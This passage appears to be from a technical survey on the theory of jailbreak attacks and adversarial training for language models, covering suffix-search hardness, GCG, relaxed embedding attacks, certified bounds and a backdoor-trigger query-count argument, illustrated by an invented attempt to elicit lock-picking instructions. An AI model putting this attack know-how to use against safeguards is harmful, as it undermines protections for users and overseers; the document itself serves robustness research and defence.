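If a prompt reaches the threshold, every step of the reply has a probability of at least 1/2, so every condition holds and the prompt encodes a valid guest list. Conversely, given a valid list, a prompt that repeats each invited guest's token $3M$ times reaches the threshold. This fails for lists that invite everybody or nobody, but a solver can check those two directly. A fast method of finding such prompts would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

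Yu and colleagues build a new transformer for every puzzle and set its weights by hand to encode the puzzle's conditions. Its embeddings have $4(N+M)$ dimensions, so the network grows with the puzzle, and only one of its layers uses attention. The theorem therefore rules out a fast algorithm that works on every transformer (unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm), but the weights of a trained chatbot may contain nothing like a hard puzzle. Similarly, software often solves large 3-SAT problems from industry, although the general problem is NP-complete. Yu and colleagues also limit their claim to globally optimal prompts, so it doesn't cover the local optima that gradient methods usually reach.

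The result still helps explain why robustness is harder to prove than vulnerability. A working prompt is a short proof that the model is vulnerable. In the hardest cases, proving that no prompt within the limit works is like proving that no guest list meets the host's conditions, and most computer scientists doubt that such claims always have short proofs.

For some target replies, no short prompt works reliably. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about $10^{90}$ suffixes of 20 tokens and about $10^{450}$ replies of 100 tokens. Each suffix, added to a given request, can make at most one reply more likely than not, so most of these replies have no suffix that does this. Yu and colleagues use a similar count to prove that every transformer has long replies that no much shorter prompt can produce reliably. They also prove that, once a reply is long enough, a much shorter prompt hardly changes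 its average loss per token. Most of the $10^{450}$ replies are gibberish, so the count doesn't show that any particular harmful reply can't be elicited reliably. But when GCG fails on a long target, it may be because no suffix works.

An attacker who can only query the model may also need impractically many queries. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* proves that, for one text-generation task, any algorithm needs at least $2^{D-1}$ queries on average, where $D$ is the length of the text in bits. In that task, the model's behaviour depends on one hidden string, and trying other strings gives no clue to it. A chatbot with a backdoor that makes it misbehave only after a secret trigger could pose the same difficulty. If the trigger were 100 random bits, the attacker would need around $10^{30}$ tries.

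### When greedy search comes close

Some NP-hard problems have fast algorithms that always get reasonably close to the best solution. The simplest are greedy, meaning they repeatedly make whichever single change helps most. GCG works roughly this way, so a guarantee for greedy search would be valuable.

The best-known guarantee requires diminishing returns, or submodularity. Let $f(A)$ be the attacker's score after making a set $A$ of word substitutions. The score is submodular if a further substitution $e$ never helps more when the attacker has already made others:

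$$f(A \cup \{e\}) - f(A) \;\ge\; f(B \cup \{e\}) - f(B) \quad \text{whenever } A \subseteq B$$

If further substitutions also never lower the score, greedy search reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score. This may not be enough for a successful attack. If the best substitutions would give a spam filter's wrong label a probability of 75%, greedy search is guaranteed to reach only 47%. At 47%, a filter with two labels would still classify the message correctly.

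In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) proved that choosing the best substitutions is NP-hard in general. They then proved submodularity for two kinds of text classifier, neither of which is a transformer. The first is a simplified convolutional network, which scores short windows of words. The proof requires that the windows don't overlap, that the final weights aren't negative, and that the attacker uses only substitutions that raise the output of every filter. The second is a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and whose memory is a single number.

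Lei and colleagues also showed that the search becomes easy if the attacker replaces the classifier's true response with a linear approximation, as GCG does to estimate the effect of each swap. Each swap then changes the approximated response by a fixed amount regardless of the others, so the attacker can choose each one separately.

Transformers can violate diminishing returns. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example for BERT, an early transformer, trained to classify film reviews. Substituting the word "get" raised the probability of the wrong label by 2.92 millionths on its own, but by 4.77 millionths after another word had been changed to "cinema". That effect is tiny, but *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) reports a larger one, also for BERT,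 in which one substitution raised the score by 0.0024 in one context and by 0.0281 after further changes. In that example, adding substitutions could also lower the score. Pairs of tokens that work only together, which can trap GCG, are an extreme case of the same problem.

Liu and colleagues do prove a guarantee that holds for any model, including transformers. Their algorithm adds, removes or exchanges one substitution at a time until no such change helps. When at least one word has more than two possible substitutes, the result $S$ compares with the best solution $C$ as follows:

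$$f(S) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(C) - \text{penalty}\big)$$

The penalty is zero if returns diminish. Otherwise it grows with the size of the worst violation and with the number of candidate substitutions. Suppose the worst violation were only as large as in the "cinema" example, a difference of 1.85 millionths. For a 20-token suffix with 32,000 options at each position, the formula would multiply this by almost 13 million, giving a penalty of about 24. The score is a probability and can't exceed 1, so a penalty this large makes the guarantee useless.

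Liu and colleagues' method still worked well in practice. It usually needed about a tenth as many queries as population-based searches to reach the same or a higher success rate, and it consistently beat the plain greedy algorithm. But these experiments compare search methods with each other and don't measure how far any of them fell short of the best possible substitutions.

### When the best score is not a successful attack

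Because of the objective gap, even a perfect search can return a harmless input. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument for classifiers. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, and this error gives no useful gradient, so trainers replace it with a smooth surrogate loss that is an upper bound on the error. Lowering the bound far enough forces the error down, but an attacker can raise the bound while the error stays at zero.

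We can put numbers on their example with ten classes. For one altered picture, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 11%, one wrong class 9% and the other eight 10% each. For another, it gives the correct class 49% and a single wrong class 51%. The usual loss, the negative log-probability of the correct class, is 2.21 for the first picture and 0.71 for the second. An attack that maximizes this loss chooses the first picture, which the classifier still labels correctly, over the second, which it mislabels.

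Robey and colleagues propose that the attack instead maximize the margin, which is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. The attack maximizes it separately for each wrong class and keeps the best result. The input with the largest possible margin fools the classifier if that margin is positive, and otherwise no permitted input does. In their experiments on small colour photographs, this simple attack matched the strongest attacks then available, which were more complicated. For a related reason, Mianjy and Arora have the attack maximize a lower bound on the error in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, and they prove that the attack then converges for two-layer networks.

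The target-string loss used against language models can fail in the same way. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, an attack on the request about the neighbour's lock compares two suffixes. The target is the opening "Sure, here is how to".

| Invented example | Suffix A | Suffix B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the target opening | 40% | 2% |
| Target-string loss | 0.92 | 3.91 |
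| Probability that the reply gives usable instructions | 1% | 60% |

Suffix A usually leads to a joke, and suffix B to a warning followed by the instructions. Even a perfect search over all suffixes would rank A above B. The trainer would then teach the model to refuse a prompt that almost never produced anything harmful, and the training data would not include B.

A complete harmful reply makes a better target than just its opening. The model gives some harmful reply at least as often as it gives that particular one, so the probability of the target is a lower bound on the probability of harm, and an attack that makes the target likely has found a real failure. But the bound can be very loose. A 100-token reply whose tokens each have a probability of 95% has an overall probability of only 0.6%, even if the model nearly always gives some paraphrase of it. The margin method doesn't remove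 this problem, because nobody can list every harmful reply to a request the way an attack on a ten-class classifier can try all nine wrong answers.

### Training on an input that is not the worst

An attack that misses the worst input may still find one that is useful for training. An input's usefulness depends on which way training on it moves the weights.

The usual justification for adversarial training is Danskin's theorem. Suppose the inner search finds the exact worst change $\delta^*$, and no other change is equally bad. Under mild smoothness conditions, the gradient of the worst-case loss is then the ordinary gradient at that one input:

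$$\nabla_\theta \left[\max_{\delta \in S(x)} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right] = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

The worst input shifts as the weights change, but near a maximum this shift has a negligible effect on the loss. The trainer can therefore hold the input fixed and take an ordinary gradient step, which lowers the worst-case loss if the step is small enough.

The theorem covers only worst-case inputs, not inputs that are merely bad. For example, a model might have a single weight $t$ and two possible inputs, with losses $1+t$ and $1-t/2$. At $t=1$ the losses are 2 and 0.5, so the first input is the worst. The gradient of its loss is 1, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves $t$ to 0.9 and lowers the worst-case loss to 1.9. If the attack returns the second input instead, the gradient is −1/2, and the same learning rate moves $t$ up to 1.05. The loss on the training input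 falls from 0.5 to 0.475, so training appears to be working, but the worst-case loss rises from 2 to 2.05.

With many weights, let $g_{\text{weak}}$ be the gradient at the input the attack found and $g_{\text{worst}}$ the gradient at the true worst one. A small step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the loss on the worst input by about

$$-\eta \; g_{\text{worst}} \cdot g_{\text{weak}}$$

Training on the weaker input therefore helps with the worst one if the two gradients point in broadly similar directions. Similar losses are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Two very different jailbreaks might both stop working once the model learns to recognize requests about other people's locks, in which case even a weak attack gives useful training data. But if the model can resist one jailbreak only by becoming more vulnerable to the other, training on prompts from a strong attack that misses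 the worst one can do harm.

A poor search can also stop training altogether. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives the example of a model with one weight $\theta$, whose loss on an input $x'$ between −1 and 1 is $\max(\theta x', 0)^2$. At $\theta=1$, the worst input is $x'=1$, with a loss of 1. But an attack that follows the gradient can stop at $x'=0$, where the gradient is zero for both the input and the weight. Training then leaves the weight unchanged, and the model stays vulnerable.

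Even training on an exact worst-case input can fail to lower the worst-case loss if several inputs tie for worst. Mądry and colleagues inferred from Danskin's theorem that a gradient step based on any one of them must lower that loss, as long as the loss gradient at that input isn't zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* refutes this with a counterexample in which the step can raise the worst-case loss at any learning rate.

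A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how this happens. Its losses on two inputs are $1+2a+b$ and $1-2a+b$, and both weights start at zero, so both losses start at 1. A gradient step on the first input with a learning rate of 0.1 gives $a=-0.2$ and $b=-0.1$. The first loss falls to 0.5, but the second rises to 1.3. If the trainer instead averages the two gradients, their $a$ components cancel, $b$ falls to −0.1, and both losses fall to 0.9.

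*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* proposes a training method based on the correct reading of the theorem. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the method collects a finite set of adversarial examples and looks for the combination of their gradients that best approximates the direction of steepest descent. That paper also describes the same failure in text models, where after a step on the worst example, a new worst example can have a higher loss than the old one had before the step. Combining gradients solves the problem of ties, but the method still needs an attack that finds the relevant inputs.

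How often training goes wrong in these ways is an empirical question. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that Danskin's theorem doesn't strictly apply to adversarial training of image models, because PGD doesn't solve the inner problem exactly. This training still seems to make the models more robust, at least against the kind of perturbation it uses.

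### Whether training and attack ever settle

Each round of adversarial training changes the model that the next attack faces, so the process may not converge even if each step is good. Suppose the trainer chooses a number $x$ between 0 and 1, the attacker chooses a number $y$ in the same range, and the loss is $(x-y)^2$. The trainer's safest choice is $x=0.5$, which limits the loss to 0.25. If the attacker replies with $y=1$, a trainer who fully adapts to this attack moves to $x=1$, and the next attack, $y=0$, raises the loss to 1. The trainer then moves to 0, the attacker returns to 1, and the cycle continues.

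Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, use the same function to show that there may be no equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side can do better by changing only its own. They prove that deciding whether even an approximate equilibrium exists is NP-hard in general. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove that alternating best responses may fail to converge even for a linear classifier, in a setting where a unique and robust equilibrium exists.

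A more modest goal is a local equilibrium, where neither side can gain more than a small amount from a small move. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that one always exists if the loss is smooth and the moves are small enough, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, although the proof that it exists gives no fast way to find it.

The standard example of a PPAD problem is like finding the end of a route through a huge network of one-way streets, where every junction has at most one way in and one way out. The route starts at a junction with a way out but no way in. It can't loop back, because that would give the starting junction a way in or another junction a second one, so it must end somewhere. With $2^{100}$ junctions, however, following it to the end could take longer than the age of the universe. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any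 in PPAD, and no fast algorithm for one is known.

Ordinary minimization is much easier. Each gradient step lowers the loss, which can't fall forever, so the search reaches an approximate local minimum in a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. When there are two opponents, each side's move can undo the other's, and no single quantity has to fall at every step. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that with two opponents, an algorithm that can only query the loss and its gradient may need exponentially many queries in the number of variables.

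Their proof relies on coupled constraints, where one side's options depend on the other's choice. Adversarial training doesn't have these, because the weights don't affect which suffixes are permitted and the suffix doesn't affect which weights the trainer may choose. In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni extended the hardness result to this case in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*. They proved that finding a local equilibrium is PPAD-hard even if every variable on both sides may take any value between 0 and 1. They name adversarial training as one of the applications.

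The attacker's side of the problem is an important source of the difficulty. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024) note in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* that efficient algorithms exist when the attacker's and defender's constraints are separate and the loss is concave in the attacker's variables. The loss then has a single peak for the attacker, who can reach it by moving uphill. The 2026 hardness result concerns losses without this property, and the losses of neural networks generally lack it.

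These theorems fit language-model training only loosely. They assume continuous choices and a smooth loss, so they apply more naturally to relaxed attacks than to token searches. They also assume that one side's loss is exactly the other's gain, which isn't true of the usual training losses for language models. A trainer doesn't need an equilibrium to get a more robust model. Most trainers stop after a fixed number of rounds, and a low loss at that point only reflects performance against the last attack. A new search may find a stronger one.

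## What theory says about training on relaxed attacks

Every attack described so far gives a lower bound on the worst case, so a failed attack never proves that a model is safe. A relaxation could in principle supply an upper bound, because the maximum over a set is at least as high as the maximum over any subset. If every permitted prompt lay in some region of embedding space, and no vector in that region made the model help the burglar, then no permitted prompt would either. CAT and LAT establish neither condition, so their protection against real text has to come from how the training generalizes.

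### When a relaxed search gives a bound

Let $F(z)$ be the log-probability of the harmful reply when the model receives the vectors $z$, so the attacker wants $F$ to be high. Let $T$ be the set of embeddings of all permitted prompts, and $R$ the relaxed set that the attack searches. If $R$ contains all of $T$, then

$$\max_{z \in T} F(z) \;\le\; \max_{z \in R} F(z)$$

PGD doesn't compute the right-hand side. It stops at some point $z_{\text{PGD}}$ in $R$, and all we know about that point is that

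$$F(z_{\text{PGD}}) \;\le\; \max_{z \in R} F(z)$$

Neither inequality relates the PGD result to the worst permitted prompt. For example, PGD might find vectors that give the harmful reply a probability of 1%, while the worst permitted prompt gives it 30% and the worst vectors in $R$ give it 90%. Both inequalities hold, but the trainer sees only the 1%. A low probability from PGD therefore doesn't put an upper bound on the probability under the worst prompt or the worst vectors, even if $R$ contains every permitted prompt.

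A guarantee needs a number $U$ that is provably at least as high as the relaxed maximum:

$$\max_{z \in T} F(z) \;\le\; \max_{z \in R} F(z) \;\le\; U$$

If $U$ corresponds to a probability of 0.1%, no permitted prompt can give this reply a higher probability. Because of the objective gap, the guarantee would cover only this reply, not its paraphrases.

A valid bound may also be too loose to be useful. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) optimized an embedding to stall a reasoning model and then tried to replace it with real tokens. The attack consistently failed after the replacement because the nearest tokens were too far from the embedding. In such cases the relaxed maximum is high, but the risk from real text may be low. Training to lower that maximum might make the model less useful in order to guard against inputs that no real text can produce.

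### Whether a small ball contains any other prompt

In CAT, the relaxed set contains every input made by moving each token embedding in the request by at most $\varepsilon$. The set never includes the request with a suffix added, however large $\varepsilon$ is. A 10-token request with a 20-token suffix has 30 embeddings, while every input in the set has 10. The trainer could pad the request with 20 placeholder tokens, but the set would then include a suffix only if each of its token embeddings was within $\varepsilon$ of the placeholder embedding it replaced.

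The set contains a substitution of token $w$ for token $v$ only if $\|E(w)-E(v)\| \le \varepsilon$. The largest radius that Xhonneux and colleagues use is 0.1 of the average embedding length. Two embeddings of average length are that close only if the angle between them is less than 6 degrees. If they are at right angles, they are about 14 times this radius apart.

Few published papers measure the actual distances between tokens. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the distance from each of the 30,522 tokens of BERT-tiny, a very small language model, to its nearest neighbour, counting only the coordinate that differs most. The median was 0.106 and the minimum 0.030. The paper's perturbations had a radius of 0.001 to 0.002, at most 7% of the smallest distance, so they could not reach another token. These are absolute distances in a different model, so we can't infer from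 them what CAT's balls contain.

In larger models, some tokens have close neighbours. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) observe that the embeddings of a word with and without a leading space are often close, as are those of some punctuation marks. They add that only a small fraction of substitutions have a negligible effect on the output. A CAT ball might therefore contain a few such tokens, which would give an attacker few substitutions to choose from.

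*NEFTune* (2023) adds random noise to embeddings during ordinary training. In a sweep over the whole vocabulary of three Llama 2 models, at most 0.4% of tokens ended up closer to a different token, even with a lot of noise. This is weak evidence that tokens are far apart, because random noise is a poor test of distance in a space with thousands of dimensions. If a neighbour is at distance $D$, noise makes it the nearest token only by moving the vector more than $D/2$ towards it. In the 4,096 dimensions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a random shift of length $r$ typically moves only about $r/64$ in any given direction, so it would need a length of roughly $32D$, whereas an attack that chooses its direction needs only $D/2$.

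Dividing each token's distance to its nearest neighbor in embedding space by the average embedding norm would directly show how many substitutions each CAT radius covers. Comparing every pair of 32,000 tokens takes about as much arithmetic as a few forward passes of a 7-billion-parameter model on a 100-token prompt.

One can also make containment true by definition. *InfoBERT* (2020) counts a text as adversarial only if each word's embedding lies within a set distance of the original word's. A ball of that radius then contains every such attack, but the definition excludes most of what a jailbreaker might write. The unlimited radius that Hu and colleagues use also guarantees containment for prompts of the same length, but PGD's result still doesn't provide a bound.

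For a latent-space attack, containment requires that another prompt produce hidden states within $\varepsilon$ of the original ones. Two prompts with very different embeddings could meet this condition if the early layers map them to similar states, which is an argument for attacking deeper layers. Whether they do depends on the model and the layer. Even then, a longer prompt has more positions than the attack perturbs.

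Training on perturbed vectors may nevertheless help a model resist text attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under their continuous attack and its loss under GCG, but their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only four models. GCG also chooses its candidates using the gradient at the prompt's embeddings, and training on small perturbations can flatten that gradient. A model might therefore do well on both measures while remaining vulnerable to suffixes that neither attack finds. In *SecPO* (2026), all six versions of continuous training did worse against prompt injections than training on a fixed set of text attacks. Between 2.2% and 7.0% of injections succeeded after continuous training, compared with 1.8% after training on the text attacks.

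### When mixing tokens is exact

The simplex relaxation satisfies containment for prompts of a fixed length, because every token is a corner of the simplex. The maximum over mixtures is therefore always an upper bound on the maximum over real prompts. The two are equal if the score is linear in the weights at each position while the other positions stay fixed. Let $p_i$ be the weight on token $i$ at one position, and $c_i$ the score with that token alone there. The score of the mixture is then a weighted average, which can't exceed its largest term:

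$$\sum_i p_i c_i \;\le\; \max_i c_i$$

The attacker can therefore replace the mixture at this position with a single token without lowering the score. Doing the same at each remaining position turns the best mixture into a real prompt that scores at least as well. The argument also works for a score that is convex in each position's weights, because a convex function on a simplex reaches its maximum at a corner.

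A spam filter that adds up a score for each word satisfies the condition, but a transformer generally doesn't. Its embedding step is linear, while attention and the later layers are not.

For a simple case where the relaxation fails, suppose an attack can use either of two tokens at one position. Let $p$ be the weight on the second token, and suppose the probability of the harmful reply is

$$4p(1-p)$$

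This is 0 at both tokens and 1 halfway between them. The relaxed maximum of 1 is a correct upper bound on the real maximum of 0, but it is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Training on this mixture would teach the model to refuse an average of two harmless tokens.

Drawing tokens at random removes this error. Instead of giving the model a mixture, the attack draws a token $s_i$ at each position, with chances given by that position's weights $p_i$ (now a whole list of weights), and takes the average score over all draws:

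$$\bar F(p_1,\dots,p_k) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{s_i \sim p_i}\big[F(E(s_1),\dots,E(s_k))\big]$$

This average is linear in each position's weights, so its maximum always equals the maximum over real prompts. In the two-token example, the average is 0 for every $p$. But computing it exactly requires scoring every possible prompt, so an attack has to estimate it from samples, each of which needs a forward pass.

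Even an exact relaxation can be hard to maximize. We can relax the guest-list puzzle from 3-SAT by letting each guest come independently with some probability. If no condition names a guest twice, the expected number of conditions met is linear in each guest's probability. This expected number can reach the total number of conditions only if a valid guest list exists, so a fast way to maximize it would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

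Gradient methods can stop short on much smaller problems. Suppose a prompt has two positions with two possible tokens each, $p$ and $q$ are the weights on the second token at each position, and the score is

$$pq + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)(1-q)$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when both positions use the second token. If both weights start below 1/3, however, gradient ascent lowers them to 0, where the score is only 1/2. GCG can get stuck in the same way when two tokens must change together, and the relaxation doesn't prevent this in this example.

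### Certified upper bounds and the convex barrier

A verifier is a program that computes a valid upper bound $U$. Exact verifiers find the relaxed maximum itself, but they are slow. One of them can take several hours on a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons, according to *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019). Faster verifiers replace the set of possible outputs with a larger one over which the maximum is easy to compute.

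Much of this work concerns networks of ReLU neurons, which output $\max(0,a)$, where $a$ is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs. If the verifier knows that $a$ lies between −1 and 1, it can replace this rule with three inequalities for the output $b$:

$$b \ge 0, \qquad b \ge a, \qquad b \le \tfrac{1}{2}(a+1)$$

Together they describe a triangle that contains every correct pair of $a$ and $b$, along with some incorrect ones. At $a=0$ the real output is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 0.5. Replacing the neurons with such triangles turns maximizing the network's output into a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The answer is an upper bound on the real network's output because the triangles exclude no real behaviour.

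The bound is loose partly because the verifier relaxes each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons receive the same $a$, and the network outputs the first neuron's value minus the second's. The real output is always 0, but at $a=0$ the relaxation lets the first neuron output 0.5 and the second 0, so the verifier computes an upper bound of 0.5. In a deep network, errors like this can accumulate from layer to layer.

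Salman and colleagues asked whether better algorithms could close the gap. They proved that a large class of verifiers can do no better than the best bound obtainable by relaxing each layer's nonlinear step separately, a limit they called the convex relaxation barrier. Computing that bound for image classifiers took more than 22 CPU-years, and it was only slightly better than the bound from an existing fast method. The smallest change PGD found that fooled a network was still 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest change the verifier could prove harmless. For the networks where they had exact answers, the verifier's bound was well short of them, which suggests that much of the gap came from the verifier and not from PGD.

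In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues partly overcame the barrier by relaxing each neuron using its separate inputs instead of only their weighted sum. Take a neuron that computes $\max(0, x_1+x_2-1)$ from two inputs between 0 and 1. The triangle relaxation allows an output of up to $(x_1+x_2)/2$, which is 0.5 when $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$. The tighter relaxation allows at most the smaller of the two inputs, which is 0 here and matches the neuron's actual output.

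Describing this relaxation in full may take exponentially many inequalities, but an algorithm can quickly find one that a proposed solution violates and add only that one. The resulting fast verifier certified more images than the best possible method limited by the old barrier. Verifiers can also get past the barrier by relaxing several neurons together, though this usually takes more computing time.

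A trainer with a good verifier could minimize $U$ instead of the loss that PGD finds. A low training loss would then guarantee robustness on the training examples. For language models, the available bounds are far too weak for this.

### How far certification of language models has come

Certified radii for language models remain tiny. According to *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, all earlier work on verifying transformers used continuous perturbations like its own, not word substitutions. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) certifies a toy classifier, based on an alternative to the transformer, to a radius of 0.0001. That is well below the average distance between a word and the same word with a letter missing. The paper uses this comparison to show the scale of the radius, not as a certificate against token attacks.

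Certificates that start from token changes must account for the effect of each change throughout the network. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) starts with a limit on the number of changed tokens, then works out their effect on the embeddings. A common next step is to multiply the largest factors by which each layer could stretch a difference, but the product can quickly become enormous. If each of 32 layers could double a difference, the bound would allow for about 4-billion-fold growth, even if no real input came close to it.

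Chen and colleagues describe full certification over tokens as intractable and offer a heuristic bound instead. It applies to a version of the model with random noise in its weights. For Qwen2.5-7B, noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 left a safety score of at least 0.9, where a score below 0.5 counts as harmful. Suppose an attacker swaps tokens whose embeddings differ by a combined distance $D$, the square root of the summed squared distances. The bound on the new score is then

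$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.9) - D/0.003\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above 0.5 only if $D$ is less than about 0.0038. The analysis considers only the embedding layer, and Chen and colleagues say that it doesn't extend to attacks that greatly change the number of tokens.

SmoothLLM, a defence analysed in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), has a guarantee for real text, but only against brittle attacks. It runs the model on several copies of a prompt with random changes to the characters and follows the majority of the results. The guarantee assumes that a suffix stops working exactly when at least $k$ of its characters change. If a suffix has 100 characters, each character has a 10% chance of changing, and $k$ is 5, the attack fails on about 98% of the copies. But attackers don't have to use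 attacks that fit this assumption. For example, the story about the retired locksmith would probably still make sense with many typing errors.

If the perturbation set is small enough, a trainer can test every input and needs no relaxation. Changing any one token of a 20-token suffix gives about 640,000 possibilities, which would take a little over two hours to test at the speed Geisler and colleagues measured for GCG. Changing any two tokens gives about 200 billion, which would take around 80 years.

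### A theorem about linear transformers

Fu and Wang explain theoretically why training on perturbed embeddings might help against attacks on the input itself. They study in-context learning, in which a model infers a rule from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contains $N$ examples followed by a new vector $x_q$. Each example is a vector $x_i$ with an answer $y_i = w \cdot x_i$. The rule $w$ differs from prompt to prompt, and the model must predict $w \cdot x_q$.

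Their model has an embedding matrix $W$ and a single layer of attention, without the nonlinear step (softmax) that ordinary attention uses. During training, the attack shifts the embedding of every example by up to $\varepsilon$ to make the squared error as large as possible. The test uses a different attack, which shifts the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$ each before the model embeds them. These altered examples stand in for an adversarial suffix. Fu and Wang prove that the expected error under the test attack is at most

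$$O\!\left(\frac{\big(1+M\rho^2/N^2\big)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right) + O(1)$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix (the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions), and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. The notation $O(\cdot)$ hides constants. A larger training radius $\varepsilon$ increases the denominator and so lowers the bound.

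The proof assumes a special symmetric starting point, gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and embeddings with no more dimensions than the inputs. It also replaces the adversarial loss with a simpler upper bound, so the theorem applies to a model trained on an upper bound on the relaxed maximum, whereas CAT trains on the lower bound that PGD finds.

A simple case shows how the training works. With one-dimensional inputs of variance 1 and a very large number of examples, Fu and Wang's solution predicts the correct answer multiplied by

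$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\varepsilon^2}$$

For $\sigma=1$, this factor is 0.99 at $\varepsilon=0.1$, 0.5 at $\varepsilon=1$ and 0.2 at $\varepsilon=2$. Training against a larger radius makes the model rely less on the examples, so an attacker who alters them has less influence. As the radius grows, the prediction approaches 0 for every prompt. An attacker can't manipulate a model that always predicts 0, but that model is useless, like a chatbot that refuses every request. The bound doesn't rule out this outcome because its $O(1)$ term doesn't shrink as $\varepsilon$ grows.

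The radius also has to be fairly large before the bound changes much. If $\sigma_{\min}$ is 1, a radius of 0.1 increases the denominator by only 0.01%. The singular values are those of the trained matrix, so they may change with the radius. The formula therefore doesn't prove that each increase in $\varepsilon$ helps.

The theorem doesn't cover discrete inputs, because its test attack can shift the examples by any small real amount. The embedding is linear, so shifting an example by a length $\rho$ moves its embedding by at most $\sigma_{\max}\rho$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value. If the training radius $\varepsilon$ is at least this large, the perturbations allowed in training include every test attack, so the containment condition holds. Fu and Wang point out that a language model also embeds tokens linearly, by multiplying one-hot vectors by a matrix. But any two different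 one-hot vectors are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, with no permitted input between them. Substituting one token for another moves the embedding by the full distance between the two tokens' embeddings, so a small training radius may not cover any substitutions.

### Testing the regularizer

The bound is lower when the embedding matrix has no very large singular values and no very small ones. Fu and Wang therefore propose ER-CAT, which adds a penalty on the spread of the singular values around their mean $\bar\sigma$ to the CAT loss:

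$$\beta \sum_i (\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

ER-CAT had a lower attack success rate than ordinary CAT in 18 of 36 combinations of model and attack, a higher rate in 13, and the same rate in 5. The tests covered six models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and used six attacks and 100 harmful requests. ER-CAT did better than CAT against all six attacks on Llama 2 7B and worse against all six on Vicuna 7B.

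ER-CAT's effect on usefulness also varied by model. Fu and Wang measured how often a language-model judge preferred a model's answers to those of an older reference model. Compared with CAT, ER-CAT raised this rate from 37% to 65% on Vicuna and from 16% to 29% on Mistral 7B, but lowered it from 46% to 30% on Llama 3.1 8B. The rate fell by between 1 and 3 percentage points on the other three models. Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT gives a better balance between robustness and usefulness.

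However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because Fu and Wang gave the adversarial part of the loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT and 0.1 in ER-CAT. The lower weight alone could make a model more useful and somewhat less robust, which is the pattern on Vicuna and, for three of the six attacks, on Mistral. In further runs on two models, varying $\beta$ between 0.2 and 1.0 had no consistent effect, which Fu and Wang attribute to the way the optimizer rescales gradients. Running ER-CAT without the penalty but with the weight still at 0.1 would separate the two explanations.

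### Training on short suffixes

Trainers who attack with real suffixes have to decide how long to make them. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, by Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), Shaopeng Fu, Liang Ding and colleagues gave theoretical and practical evidence in 2025 that training on suffixes of one length protects against quadratically longer ones. Doubling the training length would then quadruple the length of the attacks that the model can resist. This result describes a growth rate, so it doesn't imply that training on 20 tokens protects against 400.

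Containment can't explain this result, because the short suffixes are the smaller set, so the protection has to come from how the model processes its prompt. Fu and Wang built on the same theoretical framework, and in their bound the suffix length $M$ appears only in the factor $1+M\rho^2/N^2$. With $N=100$ examples and $\rho=1$, increasing $M$ from 20 to 100 raises this factor from 1.002 to 1.01. The linear model averages over all its examples, so altering more of them by a limited amount makes little difference.

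A chatbot's attention can instead concentrate on a few tokens, and one sentence can change what a long prompt asks for. Even for in-context regression, the protection depends on the limit $\rho$. Fu and Wang cite Usman Anwar and colleagues, who found that an attacker who can change a single example without limit can make a transformer predict anything.

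## Tests where a successful input is known to exist

To test whether an attack misses prompts that would have worked, researchers can withhold an input they know works and check whether the attack finds it or another input with the same effect. If the attack fails, the search has missed an input that exists, so these tests measure the search gap directly. In ordinary experiments, a failed attack looks the same whether or not a successful prompt exists, and theory can't establish how often attacks on trained models miss one.

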